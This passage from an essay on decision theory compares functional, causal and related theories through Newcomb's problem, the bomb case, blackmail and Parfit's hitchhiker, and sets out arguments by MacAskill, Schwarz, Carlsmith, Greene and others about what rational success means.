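Son-of-CDT shares this problem with FDT. A Son-of-CDT agent that adopted its plan before the prediction would also take the left box, since its plan influenced what the predictor did. Garfinkel discusses a version in which the box holds a million dollars if the predictor expects the agent to open it, and a bomb otherwise. He thinks it is deeply irrational to open the box after seeing the bomb, but that it would be rational, before the prediction, to take a pill to become someone who would open it.

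More generally, an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to face such predictors can't both endorse itself and always respect Guaranteed Payoffs. If it would pay the $100 on seeing a bomb, it could save nearly $100 on average by changing itself before the prediction. If it wouldn't pay, it violates the principle whenever the predictor errs. So anyone who thinks the bomb case refutes FDT has to accept that the correct theory is sometimes self-effacing.

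### Is FDT definite enough to test?

MacAskill also questions whether FDT gives clear advice. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes when a predictor relies only on statistics, for example when she predicts from nationality because Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

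Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept the result. They would concede little by their own standard of success, because a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one who takes only box B, and no Scot can change the prediction by changing policy.

A harder problem for FDT is distinguishing a process that predicts a choice from one that merely correlates with it. MacAskill imagines a physical process that merely correlates with people's choices, like the lesion in the smoking case, and becomes more like a predictor through many small changes. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, although nothing important seems to change there.

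MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would show none, and omits it wherever the ordinary one would show it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function in different notation if the foreign convention reverses that meaning. On this view, whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

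One reply is that the notation doesn't matter. Someone who learns the output of one calculator can work out the output of the other, and an FDT agent can use the same kind of inference to find out what depends on its choice. This handles the calculators, but FDT's recommendations then depend on how the agent reasons from the supposition that its function returns an output other than its actual one. FDT still has no accepted method for that reasoning.

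### A dollar for the blackmailer

The same conflict arises in less drastic cases. In one example from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer knows something that would ruin you and demands a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are sure that nothing like this will ever happen again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because you have already received the demand and refusing can't change that.

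FDT's advice depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will pay. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so their FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. With an error rate above 0.1%, it would pay. If ruin also costs $1,000,000 in Schwarz's example, where the demand is $1, an FDT agent refuses only if the error rate is below one in a million. FDT and Schwarz would then agree that you should pay the $1 to any blackmailer you are likely to meet.

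The disagreement remains even when the predictor is almost perfect. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his judgement from premises that both sides accept, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs that way either.

### Getting paid to change

Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt about arguments from self-modification. An agent can benefit from turning itself into almost anything if someone powerful enough rewards it for doing so. Suppose Omega will give you millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false. Likewise, a wish to change one's decision theory may show only that the change would be rewarded, not that the new theory is correct.

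The obvious response, which Carlsmith also mentions, is to count only advantages that are robust or arise in fair problems. This would count the advantage of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, but not the advantage of making the one particular mistake that Omega pays for.

The cases also differ because a belief can be true or false regardless of whether holding it is rewarded, while it is less clear that a decision has a standard of correctness apart from how well it serves the agent's goals. This makes rewards more relevant to judging decisions. A causal decision theorist can accept that and still insist on asking what *this* decision achieves, given that the predictor has already acted. Restricting the argument to fair problems therefore strengthens it but doesn't force a causal decision theorist to accept it.

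Carlsmith rejects CDT for a reason unrelated to self-endorsement. He imagines two identical deterministic programs in identical rooms, where whatever one writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's. If each must choose between sending the other a million dollars and keeping a thousand, he thinks it would be crazy to defect, because neither can defect while the other cooperates. The argument is equally good before and after the programs are copied, so it doesn't require the agent to have wished for a different theory earlier.

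### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Philosophers had proposed rules like FDT's long before FDT was named. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) discusses versions by David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, who all wanted a closer connection between being rational and doing well.

Gauthier held in 1986 that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit denies this. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should carry out the plan's later steps when the time comes. By this principle, an agent should take one box if it judges plans before the prediction, and both boxes if it judges them afterwards. Gauthier did not specify when the agent should judge them.

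Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, under which an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan. Parfit's hitchhiker still pays the driver, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. But suppose an agent plans to refuse blackmail, and someone threatens it anyway. Refusing would leave it worse off than if it had never made the plan, because without the plan it would have paid and lost less. Under the weaker rule, the agent should therefore give in, and a blackmailer who can foresee this has no reason to hold back. An agent following the rule would also pay the $100 when it sees MacAskill's bomb. The rule avoids the most shocking recommendations, but it gives up much of the protection against threats.

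McClennen proposed in 1990 that agents should be "resolute", which means carrying out the resolutions they have actually made. An agent that had already resolved to take one box when the prediction was made will take one box. But in the usual story, the agent doesn't learn about the prediction until it faces the boxes, so it has made no resolution and takes both.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids this difficulty because the agent considers what it *would* have bound itself to do, judging from its initial beliefs. Greene finds a problem with the causal version. Suppose the prediction took place at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know whether it exists before or after that moment. Let *u* be the probability it initially assigns to existing before then. With a nearly perfect predictor, binding itself to take one box gains about $999,000 if the prediction is still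 to come and loses $1,000 otherwise. The agent should bind itself only if *u* exceeds 0.001, and Greene doubts that there is a sensible way to assign *u* a value. Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem, since an agent using it considers what depends on its decision function, whenever it exists.

### What counts as success?

The slogan that rational agents should do well leaves open how to measure their success. Greene answers by treating decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. Just as a pharmacist varies the treatment and observes the disease, a decision theorist can vary either the act or the theory that the agent follows and observe the payoff.

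Varying an agent's act is a different experiment from varying its decision theory. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes always earns $1,000 more if the act varies while the prediction stays fixed. But if the theory varies before the predictor examines the agent, followers of one-boxing theories tend to get the million. Greene prefers the second experiment because it would be odd if rationality were a handicap. Greene thinks that once agents no longer differ in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who do best should be the rational ones.

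Greene follows Schelling, who thought that the best rule people can find is rational, whatever the reason it works. When Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a stranger's choice, most said heads. Standard game theory gave no reason to prefer heads, and choosing at random succeeds only half the time.

To keep the test reasonable, Greene assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and excludes payoffs that depend on which theory an agent holds. Such payoffs don't make a theory worse, just as a flu treatment is no worse because somebody poisoned the patients who took it. Greene also starts the experiment when the agent can first adopt a theory, and sets aside cases in which the predictor acted before the agent was born, because those cases test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. But Son-of-CDT and FDT differ precisely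 in cases where the prediction was made before the agent adopted a theory. So although Greene's test counts against CDT, it gives no clear reason to prefer FDT to Son-of-CDT.

MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between several meanings of success, sometimes comparing agents over a lifetime, sometimes over repeated runs of one problem, and sometimes across possible worlds that the agent isn't in. Which theory a parent should want for a daughter also depends on what the parent knows. A parent who doesn't know what a long-dead predictor left in the daughter's boxes should hope that she takes only one, but a parent who knows what is inside should hope that she follows CDT and takes both. Nobody could apply any of these theories all day, and MacAskill is glad to rely on rough rules of thumb that a brain can handle.

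Schwarz similarly argues that the result depends on which agents are compared. CDT's followers do better among people already facing a blackmailer, but FDT's followers do better if one also counts how rarely they face blackmail. He accepts that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but doesn't think FDT would always win it.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his place has no children and lives a better life. This comparison, too, depends on whom one counts, because if every son follows his father's theory, a CDT family dies out with the first man who faces the choice, and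 there are no happier CDT sons to include.

Schwarz would rather build a successful agent by changing what it wants. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones get one year each in prison if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that clone goes free and the other gets ten years. If each clone cares equally about both sentences, staying silent cuts the total from ten years to two when the other is silent, and the total is ten either way when the other confesses. CDT then permits silence whatever the other does, and recommends it if there is any chance that the other will be silent. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

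Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that people practically never face it. He does not discuss a drawback of pride, which is that a proud agent will ruin itself defying even a blackmailer whom no policy could have deterred, while a UDT agent would pay.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) offers a more precise measure: the average utility people would get if a government imposed a decision theory on the whole population, perhaps through education. The best theory is the one with the highest average. Sjölander proves that CDT never scores below EDT on this measure if people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends.

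Newcomb's problem violates the last condition, because a person's theory may also influence the prediction. With the usual amounts, average winnings are $1,000 times the share of people who take both boxes, plus $1,000,000 times the share whom the predictor expects to take one. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor predicts "both boxes" under a two-boxing theory than under a one-boxing theory. The two-boxing theory earns more on average if Δ is less than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001.

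If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and imposing a theory changes none of them, Δ is 0 and two-boxers earn $1,000 more. If she detects the change and stays 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98 and the one-boxing theory earns far more. Sjölander doesn't evaluate FDT or Son-of-CDT, but the result applies to any theory that gives everyone the same advice, provided the predictor doesn't distinguish between theories that give the same advice.

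The measure doesn't settle the dispute between FDT and Son-of-CDT. Suppose the predictor scanned everybody yesterday. A government that imposes a theory today can't change those scans, so Δ is 0 and it should choose two-boxing. If it had imposed a theory a generation ago, before the scans, it should have chosen one-boxing. The date of the law plays the same role as the date when a CDT agent adopts its successor, and a defender of FDT will ask why that date should matter.

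### How to act and what to be

One explanation for the long disagreement is that the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill thinks that CDT and EDT assess acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure an agent would do best to run. MacAskill proposes "global" CDT, which assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else by their effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even when it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. Cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

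Carlsmith suspects that the remaining dispute over Parfit's hitchhiker is mostly about whether to call paying "rational". Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays, and that one should commit to paying if one can. But he doesn't think this makes the choice easy. He imagines someone with a button that would destroy the world, as a deterrent against alien invasion. The aliens invade because they predict that nobody will press it, and the person must then decide whether to press it, regardless of which choice is called rational.

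Bensinger denies that the two sides are talking past each other. He says researchers who favor FDT mainly care about the criterion of rightness, and that "functional" refers to which outputs an agent produces, not to how it computes them. Yudkowsky and Soares also present FDT as a theory of which choices are rational, so they can't set the bomb case aside as a question about design. They think taking the left box is right.

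Focusing on design doesn't remove every disagreement either. Garfinkel notes that, under CDT, the designer of twin AI systems should make them cooperate, but a twin that already exists should adopt a procedure that defects. He tentatively expects the competing criteria to agree on most practical questions about what to build, but says they might differ when cooperation doesn't depend on causal influence.

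One defender of FDT's advice has suggested reserving the word "rational" for CDT and treating the rest as a separate study of commitment. A person would resolve today to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. That person would pay the driver and refuse most blackmail, but would also burn if the bomb's predictor made her one mistake. If only its effects justify the resolution, it should cover only predictions it can still influence, as with Son-of-CDT. The proposer thinks this limit hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. It could matter much more for a program whose original code someone has kept.
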